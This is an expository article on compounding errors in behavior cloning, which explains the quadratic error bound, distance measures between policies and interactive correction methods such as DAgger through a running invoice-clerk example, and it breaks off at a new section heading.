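# Compounding errors in behavior cloning and what imitation-based standards can guarantee

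## What does it mean to judge an AI agent by how closely it follows human behavior?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task from examples of someone else performing it. Its simplest method, behavior cloning, trains the agent to predict, step by step, what the demonstrator would do. Engineers have used it since around 1990 to steer vehicles and control robots, and the same training objective underlies modern language models. Its well-known weakness is that one small mistake can put the agent in a situation the demonstrations never covered, where further mistakes are more likely, so errors can compound over a long task. This also matters for governance, because a developer or regulator may accept an agent on the ground that it acts much as a competent person would. What such an imitation-based standard can guarantee depends heavily on how it defines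 closeness to human behavior.

Judging an agent by how closely it follows human behavior is appealing because nobody can write down every acceptable action in an open-ended task. No rulebook lists in advance every duplicate invoice, renamed supplier and mismatched total that an accounts office will meet. An experienced clerk deals with each one as it comes, and a recording of the clerk's work captures those judgments without anyone having to state them. An assessor can then compare the agent with the clerk without defining good bookkeeping. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, motivate imitation learning in general by noting that people can often easily demonstrate a behavior when they would struggle to design a reward function for it (the numerical score that trial-and-error training needs). Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and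 Imitation Learning*, adds that trial and error is sometimes unsafe. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend the imitation of humans against arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator would threaten human extinction.

Vehicle rules already use human drivers as a reference, but for results. In January 2026 a UN working party adopted a draft regulation under which automated driving systems must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. UN News (2026) reported in June that the new regulation requires manufacturers to show this through simulation, track tests and road trials. A car that brakes earlier than any person would can meet this requirement, and the early braking may be what makes it safe. Under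 an imitation-based standard, the same braking would count as a departure from the human reference.

### Basic terms and a running example

Suppose a clerk processes supplier invoices on a computer, and a developer trains an agent on recordings of the clerk's work. At each step, the agent faces a *situation* (most papers say "state"), which consists of the invoice, the screen, and the results of earlier steps. It takes an *action*, such as typing an amount or approving a payment. Its *policy*, π, is the rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each possible action a in each situation s. The clerk also has a policy, π⋆, although nobody could write it out in full. A *run* is a complete sequence of situations and actions, from opening the invoice to filing it, and the *horizon*, T, is the number of decisions in a run.

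Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the usual way to score a policy. Each action in each situation has an expected cost C between 0 and 1. In the accounts office that might be 0 for an entry that can stand and 1 for an entry that a colleague has to undo. The total cost J is the expected sum over a run:

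J(π) = E[C(s₁, a₁) + C(s₂, a₂) + … + C(s_T, a_T)] = T × (average cost over the situations that π reaches)

The average is over the situations the policy itself reaches, which differ between policies because each action affects what appears on the screen next. Here d(π) is the mix of situations the agent produces over a run, and d(π⋆) is the mix the clerk produces.

Theory papers usually call the demonstrator "the expert", but the demonstrator need not be skilled. Foster and colleagues allow any policy in that role, good or bad. Theorists try to bound J(π) − J(π⋆), which is how much worse the agent does than the clerk. An agent that copied a careless clerk exactly would score zero, which counts as a perfect result.

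If the agent has a per-step error ε of 0.001, its action differs from the clerk's in one step out of a thousand on average. That figure is incomplete until the assessor says whether the average covers the situations the clerk encounters or those the agent encounters.

Companies do collect recordings of this kind. In April 2026 Meta announced that it would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks, saying that its models "need real examples" of how people use computers. After more than 1,500 people signed a workers' petition against the program, Meta let staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Later in June the company was to pause the whole program for an unknown period (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track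 employees*).

### Behavior cloning and covariate shift

To clone the clerk, a developer collects recorded runs, splits them into pairs of situation and action, and fits a model to predict the action from the situation, much like training a model to recognize handwriting. The usual training loss is the log loss, −ln π(a | s), where a is the action the clerk took. The loss is about 0.001 if the model gave that action a probability of 0.999, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. Santana points out that this procedure assumes each pair is independent of the others, and so ignores the links between consecutive actions in a run.

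The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes behavior cloning as simple, effective and broadly applicable, but names covariate shift as one of the main obstacles to deploying trustworthy cloned policies. Covariate shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those that the agent's own actions lead to.

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University saw the problem early, while building ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevy van. The first version, described in *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989), learned from 1,200 computer-generated road scenes labeled with the correct steering direction, rather than from a person. It drove the van at half a meter per second along a 400-meter path through woods. Pomerleau hoped to train the next version on a human driver, but warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough. The network would also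 need examples of returning to the road center after a mistake.

Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* trained a network to steer a van by imitating a human driver. The person steers down the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of a van that has drifted away from it, as the van sometimes will when the network is driving. Pomerleau therefore shifted each camera image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of a quarter of a meter, and adjusted the driver's steering direction to suit each shifted position. With these extra images, the network learned to steer the van at up to 20 miles per hour from about five minutes of watching a person drive. This worked because Pomerleau knew beforehand how the van could drift and could calculate the right response. An invoice agent can go wrong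 in far more ways than drifting left or right, and no formula turns the clerk's normal work into examples of recovery.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, credit Pomerleau with first observing this effect and say it arises because an agent's past actions shape the inputs to its next decision. Their example is a car that learns to stop at a yellow light. In the recordings, a driver who is braking at one instant is almost always braking at the next, so a cloned policy can predict the human very well by repeating the last action. The fault appears only when the policy drives, because once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. The invoice agent could acquire a similar habit if the clerk tends to approve invoices in long batches. Approving whatever follows an approval would then match the recordings closely, but one wrong approval would lead to more.

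### Three meanings of "close to the clerk"

The easiest comparison measures *agreement on the clerk's situations*. The assessor sets aside some recordings before training, presents the agent with each situation in them, and counts how often its choice differs from the clerk's. The error ε is then an average over d(π⋆). Nobody has to run the agent or consult the clerk again, and behavior cloning directly minimizes this type of error.

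To measure *agreement on the agent's situations*, the assessor lets the agent do the work and asks the clerk what they would have done in each situation the agent reached. Now ε is an average over d(π). Ross and colleagues treat this average as what training should minimize, and note that nobody can compute d(π) in advance or sample it without running the agent. The method also takes the demonstrator's time. In tasks like driving, Spencer and colleagues observe that people find it hard to supply correct actions quickly while someone else's actions control the car.

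The two error rates can differ widely for the same agent. Suppose the invoice agent has an error of 0.001 on the clerk's situations, but spends 5 percent of its steps on records it opened by mistake, where it disagrees with the clerk half the time. Its error on its own situations is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.026, which is about 26 times its error on the clerk's situations. A report that gives only "the per-step error" could be referring to either number.

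An assessor can also look for *similarity of whole runs*, meaning that the agent's complete runs contain the same things as the clerk's, with the same frequencies. This requires running the agent but asking the clerk nothing new, and it can reveal differences that per-step agreement misses. Suppose the agent pays the wrong bank account at one step of a hundred-step run, no later screen shows the mistake, and the agent does exactly what the clerk would do at every other step. It agrees with the clerk at 99 steps out of 100 despite having sent the money to the wrong account. Even a close match of actions doesn't establish that the job got done. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that successfully carries out every motion of washing a cup without establishing that the cup is clean.

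*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy et al., 2021) sorts imitation methods along nearly the same lines, by what they match and what they need to do it. Methods that match on recorded situations need only the recordings. Methods that match on the learner's own situations need both trial runs and a demonstrator who will answer questions. A third class needs only trial runs and compares the situations and actions that runs contain on average, which is a somewhat looser test than comparing complete runs. The paper proves that the differences in what these classes can guarantee are inherent to the problem, so better algorithms cannot remove them. With recordings alone, the worst-case gap between the learner's performance and the demonstrator's grows with the square of the horizon.

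A recent experiment shows that a clone can follow its demonstrator more closely in one sense but not in another. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, cloned a player of Klask, a tabletop game in which each side moves a magnetic peg to knock a ball into the other's goal. The demonstrator was itself a program that had learned by trial and error, and it won only 10 percent of its games against a recreational human. As the researchers increased the recorded play from 80,000 steps to 5 million, the share of variation in the demonstrator's actions that the clone could account for in held-out situations rose steadily from 0.44 to 0.67. But at all four data sizes, the clone finished about 0.015 goals per episode behind the demonstrator. A separate clone, trained on human games, let its peg drift to the walls of the board, where the human players did not go.

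Sohm and colleagues read the flat results as consistent with compounding error, and that caution seems appropriate because the opponent also shapes the situations in Klask, and they have not isolated its effect. The network was also small, and even at its best it left a third of the variation unexplained. The measurements do show that as the data increased sixtyfold, the network's score on the demonstrator's situations improved with no detectable gain in the task.

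### Measuring the distance between two policies

Counting disagreements works when the clerk always does the same thing in the same situation, but people vary. Suppose that when the total is slightly off, the clerk approves the invoice 90 percent of the time and queries the supplier 10 percent of the time. A perfect copy of the clerk would act with the same probabilities and would still differ from the clerk's recorded action in 18 percent of cases. It makes more sense to compare the probabilities. Let P = (0.9, 0.1) be the clerk's distribution over the two actions, and let Q = (0.8, 0.2) be the distribution of an agent that approves 80 percent of the time.

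Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

Here the total variation distance is ½ (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. If an agent meets a standard that requires the distance between its runs and the clerk's runs to be at most 0.05, then no event, such as a duplicate payment or a late filing, can be more than five percentage points more likely with the agent than with the clerk.

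Hellinger distance compares square roots of probabilities, and theorists mostly use its square:

H²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(a) − √Q(a))²

The squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions above is about 0.020. Foster and colleagues use this form, which ranges from 0 to 2; some textbooks halve it. The square roots give extra weight to differences in rare actions. If the clerk always approved and the agent approved only 90 percent of the time, total variation would still be 0.1, but squared Hellinger distance would be about 0.103, roughly five times its earlier value. Foster and colleagues prefer it for analyzing log loss because it stays bounded even where log loss is unbounded.

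KL divergence (for Kullback–Leibler) averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) ln (P(a) / Q(a))

The divergence is asymmetric. It is 0.037 from clerk to agent and 0.044 from agent to clerk. The gap can be much wider. If the agent sometimes does something the clerk never does, the agent-to-clerk divergence is infinite, while the clerk-to-agent divergence may be tiny. Training on log loss reduces the clerk-to-agent divergence, because the average log loss on the clerk's actions equals that divergence plus a constant that doesn't depend on the agent.

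KL divergence also adds up over steps. The clerk-to-agent divergence between whole runs is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the situations that the clerk reaches. The environment's own randomness cancels out, because it treats both alike. This makes the invoice example easy to work through. Let the clerk always act the same way in a given situation, and let the agent depart from the clerk with probability 0.001 in every situation that the clerk reaches. The distances between their whole runs are then:

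| Horizon T | Total variation | Squared Hellinger | KL, clerk to agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 0.787 | 1.001 |

The total variation column gives the probability that the agent departs from the clerk at least once, 1 − 0.999ᵀ. With the same per-step error, most of the agent's hundred-step runs are ones the clerk could have produced, but most of its thousand-step runs are not. None of the figures depends on what the agent does after its first departure, so an agent that goes straight back to the clerk's routine has the same distances as one that ruins the rest of the invoice.

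## Why can small imitation errors grow with the square of the task's length?

An agent that departs from the clerk's routine in one run out of ten might do almost no harm, or it might ruin every one of those runs. A limit on its total cost therefore has to allow for whatever can happen after the first departure. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the limit on a cloned policy's extra cost grows with the square of the horizon. Ross and colleagues restated the result a year later. If the agent's per-step error on the demonstrator's situations is ε, then

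J(π) ≤ J(π⋆) + T²ε

The inequality holds for every cost function with values between 0 and 1, and held-out recordings of the clerk are enough to estimate ε. For a run of 100 steps and an error of 0.001, the limit is 10, so on average the agent leaves colleagues at most ten more entries to undo per run than the clerk does.

### The proof in two steps

Suppose the clerk always acts the same way in a given situation. Imagine the clerk and the agent working through the same invoice on two computers, with everything that depends on chance, such as the supplier's replies, turning out alike on both. Until their first disagreement they see the same screens. The agent's first departure therefore happens in a situation that the clerk has also reached, and those are the situations on which the assessor measured ε. Let ε_t be the probability that the agent disagrees with the clerk at step t of the clerk's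 run, so that ε is the average of these T numbers. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities (the "union bound"), so the chance of a departure somewhere in the run is at most

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T = Tε

With 100 steps and an error of 0.001, at most one run in ten departs.

The other step is to bound the extra cost of a run in which the agent departs from the clerk's path. After a departure, ε no longer limits the agent's behavior, because the agent may be in situations that the clerk never visits. The cost of each step can then be as high as 1, and the total for the run can be as high as T. If at most a fraction Tε of runs depart, and each departure adds at most T to the run's cost, the average extra cost is at most Tε × T = T²ε.

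Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, prove a version of the theorem this way, using rewards instead of costs. They call a run good if the two policies agree at every step, and bad otherwise. Good runs are equally likely under both policies and contribute equally to both totals, so only bad runs can make the totals differ.

The proof's bound is slightly loose, since an error halfway through a run can spoil only the second half. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) sketches a more precise count. If the error rate is ε at every step, the first error falls at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and an agent that never recovers loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Its expected loss is therefore at most εT(T + 1)/2, or about half of T²ε. Only an agent that makes all its errors at the very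 start of a run can reach the full T²ε.

Real clerks vary, and counting disagreements then gives a much weaker guarantee. If the demonstrator sometimes acts differently in the same situation and the learner never does, Syed and Schapire's bound is 2√ε T². With an error of 0.001 and ten steps, this bound is 6.3 out of a possible 10, compared with 0.1 for a predictable clerk. Rajaraman and colleagues recover the T²ε bound by defining ε as the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the situations the demonstrator encounters.

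### Cost at every step and a single bad event

Many of the things an assessor worries about either happen in a run or do not, such as a payment to the wrong account. For these the square disappears. Two runs that never diverge contain the same events, so the agent can make any event E more likely only through the runs that depart:

P(E under the agent) ≤ P(E under the clerk) + Tε

Doubling the task's length doubles this limit but quadruples the limit on total cost. The second factor of T appears only because an agent that has made a mistake can keep incurring cost at every remaining step.

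*On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2019) derives the two factors of the horizon separately, for tasks with no fixed end. Each step's weight is the previous step's weight multiplied by γ, a number just below 1. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which replaces the horizon and equals 100 when γ is 0.99. The total variation distance between the distributions of situations that the two policies visit grows at most in proportion to this effective horizon. The gap in total reward can grow with its square, because total reward is average reward multiplied by the effective horizon, which adds the second factor.

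Linear growth may still be far too much for rare events, because Tε is added to the clerk's rate however low that rate is. Suppose the clerk pays the wrong account in one run out of 10,000. For an agent with an error of 0.001 over 100 steps, the upper limit on its rate of doing so is 10.01 percent, about a thousand times the clerk's rate. For the assessor to be sure that the agent pays the wrong account at most twice as often as the clerk, the agent's error would have to be one in a million or less.

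### Tasks in which the growth is real

Imitation loss can grow with the square of the task's length even in a task with only three situations. In the version Janson teaches at Harvard (*Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, 2024), the demonstrator's first action leads to a situation that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the demonstrator stays there. The agent takes the same first action with probability 1 − Tε. Otherwise it enters a situation that gives no reward and stays there until the end. Its expected loss is εT(T − 1), but its average error per step is only ε, because it can go wrong at just one of the T steps on the demonstrator's path, with probability Tε. The agent also acts wrongly in the situation with no reward, but those errors do not count toward ε because the demonstrator never goes there.

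An invoice agent could behave the same way if it opened the wrong supplier's record at the first step in 10 percent of runs, and all 100 entries in those runs then had to be undone. Measured in the situations the clerk encounters and averaged over the 100 steps, its error is ε = 0.001. The expected number of entries to undo is 0.1 × 100 = 10 per run. If the clerk makes no mistakes, this is exactly T²ε, with T = 100.

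Ross and colleagues report that the total cost in Ross and Bagnell's example is (1 − εT)J(π⋆) + T²ε. The agent incurs the maximum cost T in a fraction εT of its runs and does as well as the demonstrator in the rest. Its extra cost is therefore εT(T − J(π⋆)), which is smaller when the demonstrator's own cost J(π⋆) is higher.

Theorists call a bound of this kind tight because an assessor who knows only ε cannot promise anything better than T²ε. Ross and Bagnell's example proves this, but it does not prove that training would ever produce the bad policy. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning matches the expert's performance on that example after a single recorded demonstration.

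Rajaraman and colleagues close much of that gap. For every method of learning from N recorded runs, they construct a task with |S| situations in which the expected loss is at least proportional to |S|T²/N, up to the maximum of T. In situations missing from the recordings, the learner knows neither what the demonstrator would do nor where any action leads, so it has to guess, and in the constructed task a wrong guess leads to losses for the rest of the run. Behavior cloning matches this rate when the demonstrator is predictable. The construction assumes that the learner can infer nothing about one situation from another, and sharper bounds exist for policies trained on log loss under other assumptions.

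An older example, which Kääriäinen gave in 2006, concerns sequences. A program learns to predict the next output from the previous correct one, with error rate ε. In use it receives its own previous output instead, and so builds on its own mistakes. Over T steps the expected number of mistakes can be

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

The same formula describes an agent that carries a yes-or-no value from step to step, such as whether a supplier's prices include tax, and accidentally flips it with probability ε at each step. After t steps the value is wrong if it has been flipped an odd number of times, which has probability (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2. Adding these probabilities over all T steps gives the formula.

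The table compares this example with others at an error of 0.001. In the column for isolated mistakes, each mistake affects only one step. In the column for lasting mistakes, the first mistake spoils every step from then on.

| Horizon T | Isolated mistakes (Tε) | Kääriäinen's example | Lasting mistakes | Limit (T²ε) | Chance of a flawless run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.1 | 0.990 |
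| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 10 | 0.905 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 368 | 1,000 | 0.368 |

In Kääriäinen's example, the error count rises about 87-fold between 10 and 100 steps, close to the hundredfold rise that quadratic growth would give. After that the growth slows, because the chance that the value is wrong at any step cannot exceed one half.

At 1,000 steps the limit equals the length of the run. A run of T steps can't have more than T spoiled steps, so the theorem adds no information once T reaches 1/ε. For an agent that agrees with the clerk 99 percent of the time, that happens at 100 steps. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore write the limit as the smaller of T and T²ε. The limit is demanding even for runs much shorter than 1/ε. Keeping the limit below one extra spoiled step in a 1,000-step run would require an error rate below one in a million, and a run twice as long would require a quarter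 of that rate.

### The chance of a flawless run

People often mistake a different calculation for an explanation of compounding errors. It gives the chance of finishing T steps without a mistake as (1 − ε)^T, shown in the last column of the table. By this calculation, an agent that is right 99.9 percent of the time will finish 1,000 steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time.

The arithmetic is correct if the chance of a first error is ε at every step, but it leaves out what happens after an error. It applies equally to a typist whose slips never affect the next word. In the table, isolated and lasting mistakes both give a 37 percent chance of a flawless run at 1,000 steps, but the expected number of bad steps is 1 for isolated mistakes and 368 for lasting ones. Compounding accounts for the difference. The share of runs with at least one error, 1 − (1 − ε)^T, rises almost in a straight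 line at first, then levels off, and never exceeds Tε, so it does not grow exponentially despite the exponent.

The formula also fails when errors come in clusters. Suppose the agent cannot read one supplier's invoices, which make up one run in a thousand, and disagrees with the clerk at every step of those runs. Its per-step error is again 0.001, but 99.9 percent of its runs are flawless, while the formula gives about 90 percent for runs of 100 steps. At the other extreme, if no run contains more than one disagreement, exactly 90 percent are flawless. An agent that fails only on the one supplier can add at most 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 to the average cost of a run, a hundredth of the theorem's limit. An assessor with complete recordings can calculate this tighter limit by replacing Tε with the share of the clerk's runs in which the agent disagrees at least once.

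### No way back after a mistake

The worst case requires that one wrong action spoil everything that follows. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) gives a small example of this, with a starting point and two "absorbing" situations, which no action can leave. The example shows that error that grows with the square of the effective horizon is unavoidable in the worst case. Many tasks are more forgiving, so Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, advises reading T as how long one mistake can propagate rather than as the number of decisions in the task.

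Suppose the accounts office's agent processes ten invoices a day at 100 steps each, and a mistake on one invoice has no effect on the next. The extra cost is then at most 10 per invoice, or 100 for the day, compared with 1,000 if a single mistake could spoil the rest of the day. The cost can grow with the square of the number of steps per invoice, but only in proportion to the number of invoices. If the agent saves a wrong bank account to the supplier's permanent record, the mistake carries over to later invoices and the smaller limit no longer applies.

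Even where recovery from an error is possible, an agent may not have learned to recover. Bagnell describes a program that learned to steer a car in a video game from recordings of a person driving. Its errors on held-out recordings were close to its errors in training, so it had not simply memorized the examples, and a simple linear predictor was adequate for the task. It still left the road about three or four times per lap, and more recordings did not fix this. A person who had drifted toward the edge would have steered back, but the recordings, like those of Pomerleau's driver, contained hardly any examples of this. The program therefore failed even though recoverability, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards, would be small on such a road. The example does not test whether cost grows with the square of the horizon, because Bagnell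 does not compare laps of different lengths.

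## How do corrections during training, as in DAgger, reduce the growth?

To supply the examples of recovery that Bagnell's steering program lacked, a person can let the program drive and note, at each point it reaches, what the right steering would have been. Ross and colleagues show how much this can help. Suppose the learner disagrees with the demonstrator at a fraction ε of steps, averaged this time over the situations that the learner itself reaches. Let u be the task's recoverability, so that one wrong action costs at most u if the demonstrator takes over. Then

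J(π) ≤ J(π⋆) + uTε

One factor of T in the T²ε bound has given way to u, which can stay small however long the task is.

### Swapping the learner for the demonstrator one step at a time

Let J_t be the expected cost of a run in which the invoice agent takes the first t actions and the clerk takes all the rest. Then J_0 is the clerk's own cost and J_T is the agent's, so the agent's extra cost is a sum of T small changes:

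J(π) − J(π⋆) = (J_1 − J_0) + (J_2 − J_1) + … + (J_T − J_(T−1))

The arrangements behind J_(t−1) and J_t differ only at step t, where the agent acts in one and the clerk in the other. In both, the agent handles every step before t, so both reach step t with the same mix of situations, the one the agent's own actions produce. The clerk handles every step after t in both. The two costs can differ only if the agent and the clerk choose differently at step t, which happens with probability ε_t and adds at most u to the cost. Each change from J_(t−1) to J_t is therefore at most uε_t, and since ε is the average of the ε_t, the T changes add up to at most uTε.

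In the proof of the T²ε bound, the agent kept acting after its first mistake, and nothing limited what it did next. Here, each term in the sum covers one mistake, with the clerk taking over afterward, and the agent's later mistakes are counted in their own terms.

With T = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and u = 2, the limit on the extra cost is 2, compared with 1,000 under the T²ε bound. A u of 2 would suit an office where a wrong entry spoils one other entry before the clerk can correct the problem. This comparison slightly favors the new bound, because an error of 0.001 is harder to achieve on the agent's own situations than on the clerk's. An agent with an error of 0.001 on the clerk's situations and 0.026 on its own, like the one that sometimes opens the wrong record, has a limit of about 52, which is still far below 1,000.

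Corrections do not improve the bound when u is of order T. If the agent deletes a supplier's file at the first step and the clerk cannot restore it, all 1,000 entries may be wrong, whether the agent or the clerk makes them. Then u is 1,000 and uTε is 1,000 again. Corrections teach the learner to recover as the demonstrator would, so they don't help when the demonstrator could not recover either. Similarly, Rajaraman and colleagues show that letting the learner query a deterministic demonstrator does not improve the worst case, where a wrong guess spoils the rest of the run.

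At the other extreme, u is at most 1 if the cost counts disagreements with the demonstrator, because a demonstrator never disagrees with itself. Ross and colleagues also show that u stays constant as the task gets longer if the demonstrator recovers quickly from a mistake. If the effect of a mistake shrinks by a tenth at every step, u is about 10 whether the task has a hundred steps or a million.

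### From forward training to DAgger

The theorem assumes a learner that already makes few errors in the situations it encounters. Such a learner is hard to train because those situations depend on the policy being trained. Ross and Bagnell addressed this in 2010 with *forward training*, which uses a separate policy for each step. The developer trains a policy for step 1, runs it to see what situations arise at step 2, trains a second policy on those, and so on. Each policy therefore learns from the same mix of situations it will face. But a 1,000-step task requires training 1,000 policies in sequence, and if training stops early, the resulting policy can't complete the task.

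The same two researchers proposed *SMILe* (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) for long tasks. The demonstrator takes every action at first. In each round, the developer trains a new policy on the situations that the current mixture reaches, then gives it a small fraction α of the demonstrator's share of the decisions. After n rounds the demonstrator acts with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, and at the end the developer removes the demonstrator and rescales the other policies' probabilities. For error growth that is nearly linear in T, the theory requires α of order 1/T² and about T² log T rounds, which is around seven million for a 1,000-step task. The final mixture also picks at random among policies of uneven quality, so a poor early policy still chooses some of the actions.

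Ross and colleagues replaced both methods with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which keeps one policy and one growing dataset. Line by line, it runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any initial policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, form a data-collecting policy πᵢ = βᵢπ⋆ + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ. At each step the demonstrator acts with probability βᵢ, and the learner acts otherwise.
3. Run πᵢ on the task for T steps, once or several times.
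4. Ask the demonstrator for the right action in every situation these runs reached, including those where the learner did the acting.
5. Add the new pairs of situation and action to D, keeping everything from earlier rounds.
6. Train π̂ᵢ₊₁ on the whole of D, then return to line 2.
7. After N rounds, return the policy that does best in validation.

The mixing parameter β usually starts at 1, which makes the first round ordinary behavior cloning. The simplest version then sets β to zero, and Ross and colleagues report that this often works best. A slower decay, such as halving β every round, keeps the demonstrator from having to label the mistakes of a nearly untrained policy. But over a run of T steps the demonstrator intervenes at least once with probability up to Tβ, so the data don't closely match the situations the learner reaches on its own until β is well below 1/T. With T = 1,000 and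 β halving each round, β first drops below 1/T in round 11. The analysis only requires that the average of β over all rounds go to zero.

### No-regret learning and the best policy in hindsight

The guarantee for DAgger comes from *online learning*, a branch of machine learning in which the learner commits to a choice in each round before finding out how good it was. In DAgger the choice is a policy π̂ᵢ. The loss of any policy π in round i is the rate at which it disagrees with the demonstrator on the situations that π̂ᵢ reached (taking β as zero). The *regret* is the learner's average loss over all rounds minus the average loss of the best policy in hindsight, the single policy that would have done best on those same rounds. A method is *no-regret* if its regret γ_N shrinks to zero as the number of rounds N grows.

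Each retraining on all the data so far amounts to choosing the policy that would have done best up to now. Online learning theorists call this Follow-the-Leader, and it is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that the loss curves upward at least as sharply as some parabola.

The rest takes three lines. Write ε_N for the average loss of the best policy in hindsight. By the definition of regret, the learner's average loss over the rounds is ε_N + γ_N. At least one round must have a loss no higher than the average, and the loss of π̂ᵢ in its own round is its error on its own situations. So one of the policies in the sequence satisfies the condition of the swapping theorem with an error of at most ε_N + γ_N, and its extra cost is at most

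uT(ε_N + γ_N)

For strongly convex losses, γ_N falls roughly as 1/N. Ignoring logarithms, a number of rounds of order uT is then enough to reduce the regret's contribution to a constant, leaving a bound of uTε_N plus that constant. In the example with T = 1,000 and u = 2, this means on the order of 2,000 rounds, with unlimited runs in each. With only a few runs per round, the proof requires on the order of u²T² rounds, or millions, although Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis would need only about T. Their experiments used 20 rounds. The formal guarantee therefore gives a reason to expect the method to work, but it hardly covers the method's actual use. This analysis also assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep neural networks do not have. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, prove a guarantee for a different algorithm without any convexity condition,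 but they assume that the learner can sample from a distribution that covers every situation its candidate policies might reach.

### When no policy fits all the data

Li and Zhang also distinguish the regret, which shrinks with more rounds, from the best policy's own loss, ε_N. That loss is zero if the demonstrator is predictable and the learner's class of policies contains the demonstrator's. Otherwise, more rounds may not reduce it. Suppose the clerk settles some cases by telephone and the agent never hears the calls. If even the best policy must then disagree with the clerk in 5 percent of the collected situations, the bound is 2 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 100 entries, however many rounds the office runs.

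ε_N measures the best fit to situations that the learner's earlier policies happened to produce, not the best that any policy could do on the task. A bad start can make those situations misleading. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) constructs a task of three decisions where this happens. The learner can only go left every time or go right every time. Always going left is better. In a quarter of runs the learner ends up on the right-hand branch by chance and disagrees with the demonstrator twice, and in the others it makes no mistakes. It therefore averages half a disagreement per run, while always going right produces one in every run.

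On the right-hand branch, however, the demonstrator goes right too. If the first few demonstrations happen to come mostly from that branch, DAgger begins with "always right". Each of its runs then adds one "left" label and two "right" labels to the data, so it keeps that policy. The guarantee still holds, because on those runs "always right" disagrees with the demonstrator once and "always left" would disagree twice. Plain behavior cloning, given enough demonstrations, settles on "always left". The chance of the bad start falls quickly as the number of initial demonstrations rises, so the example is more a warning about the theorem's wording than a prediction of what usually happens.

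Counting every disagreement with the expert equally causes a different problem. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of learning to drive beside a cliff. Once a car has gone over the edge, the expert just steers straight, which is very easy to imitate, so a learner that only minimizes disagreement may learn to drive off the cliff. The paper's alternative, AggreVaTe, lets the learner try an action at a random moment, hands control to the expert for the rest of the run, and records the cost that follows. The learner then trains to choose actions with a low recorded cost. This requires someone to measure cost, which imitation was supposed to avoid, and it can fail when the expert is much better than any policy the learner can represent. For example, if the expert can drive safely along a narrow cliff road, that road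 gets a low recorded cost, so the learner may choose it even though it will fall off.

### The experiments of 2011

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task, using simple linear predictors. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person steered around a track floating in space, where the kart could fall off at any point. The learner set the steering five times a second from an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labeled images. Adding more laps of the person's own driving did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 20 rounds, SMILe still fell about twice per lap. DAgger almost never fell after five rounds and had stopped falling after 15.

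For Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future. The learner saw only features of the screen and pressed four buttons. Each round added 5,000 examples, and the score was the average distance covered in randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Behavior cloning stopped improving early. Mario often got stuck against an obstacle, and the planner's recordings never showed how to get free because it always jumped well before reaching one. DAgger scored 2,980 with β set to zero after the first round and 3,030 with β halved each round. It beat SMILe and SEARN, an older method that also blends successive policies. When β fell by only a tenth each round, DAgger learned more slowly and was still improving when the test ended.

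In the handwriting task, which involved no physical world, the program read about 6,600 words one letter at a time, using its guess for each letter to help with the next. It got 82 percent of characters right when it ignored the previous letter, 83.6 percent when it had trained with the previous letter always correct, and 85.5 percent with DAgger. The gain is modest, and one version of SEARN did about as well. Only a small part of the input depended on earlier guesses, so a wrong guess had less effect on later ones.

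The games show that corrections can fix a failure that more demonstrations do not, and that this can take a few rounds instead of thousands. Ross and colleagues did not vary task length, so their results do not test whether the cost grows in proportion to T.

### Labels from people who are not in control

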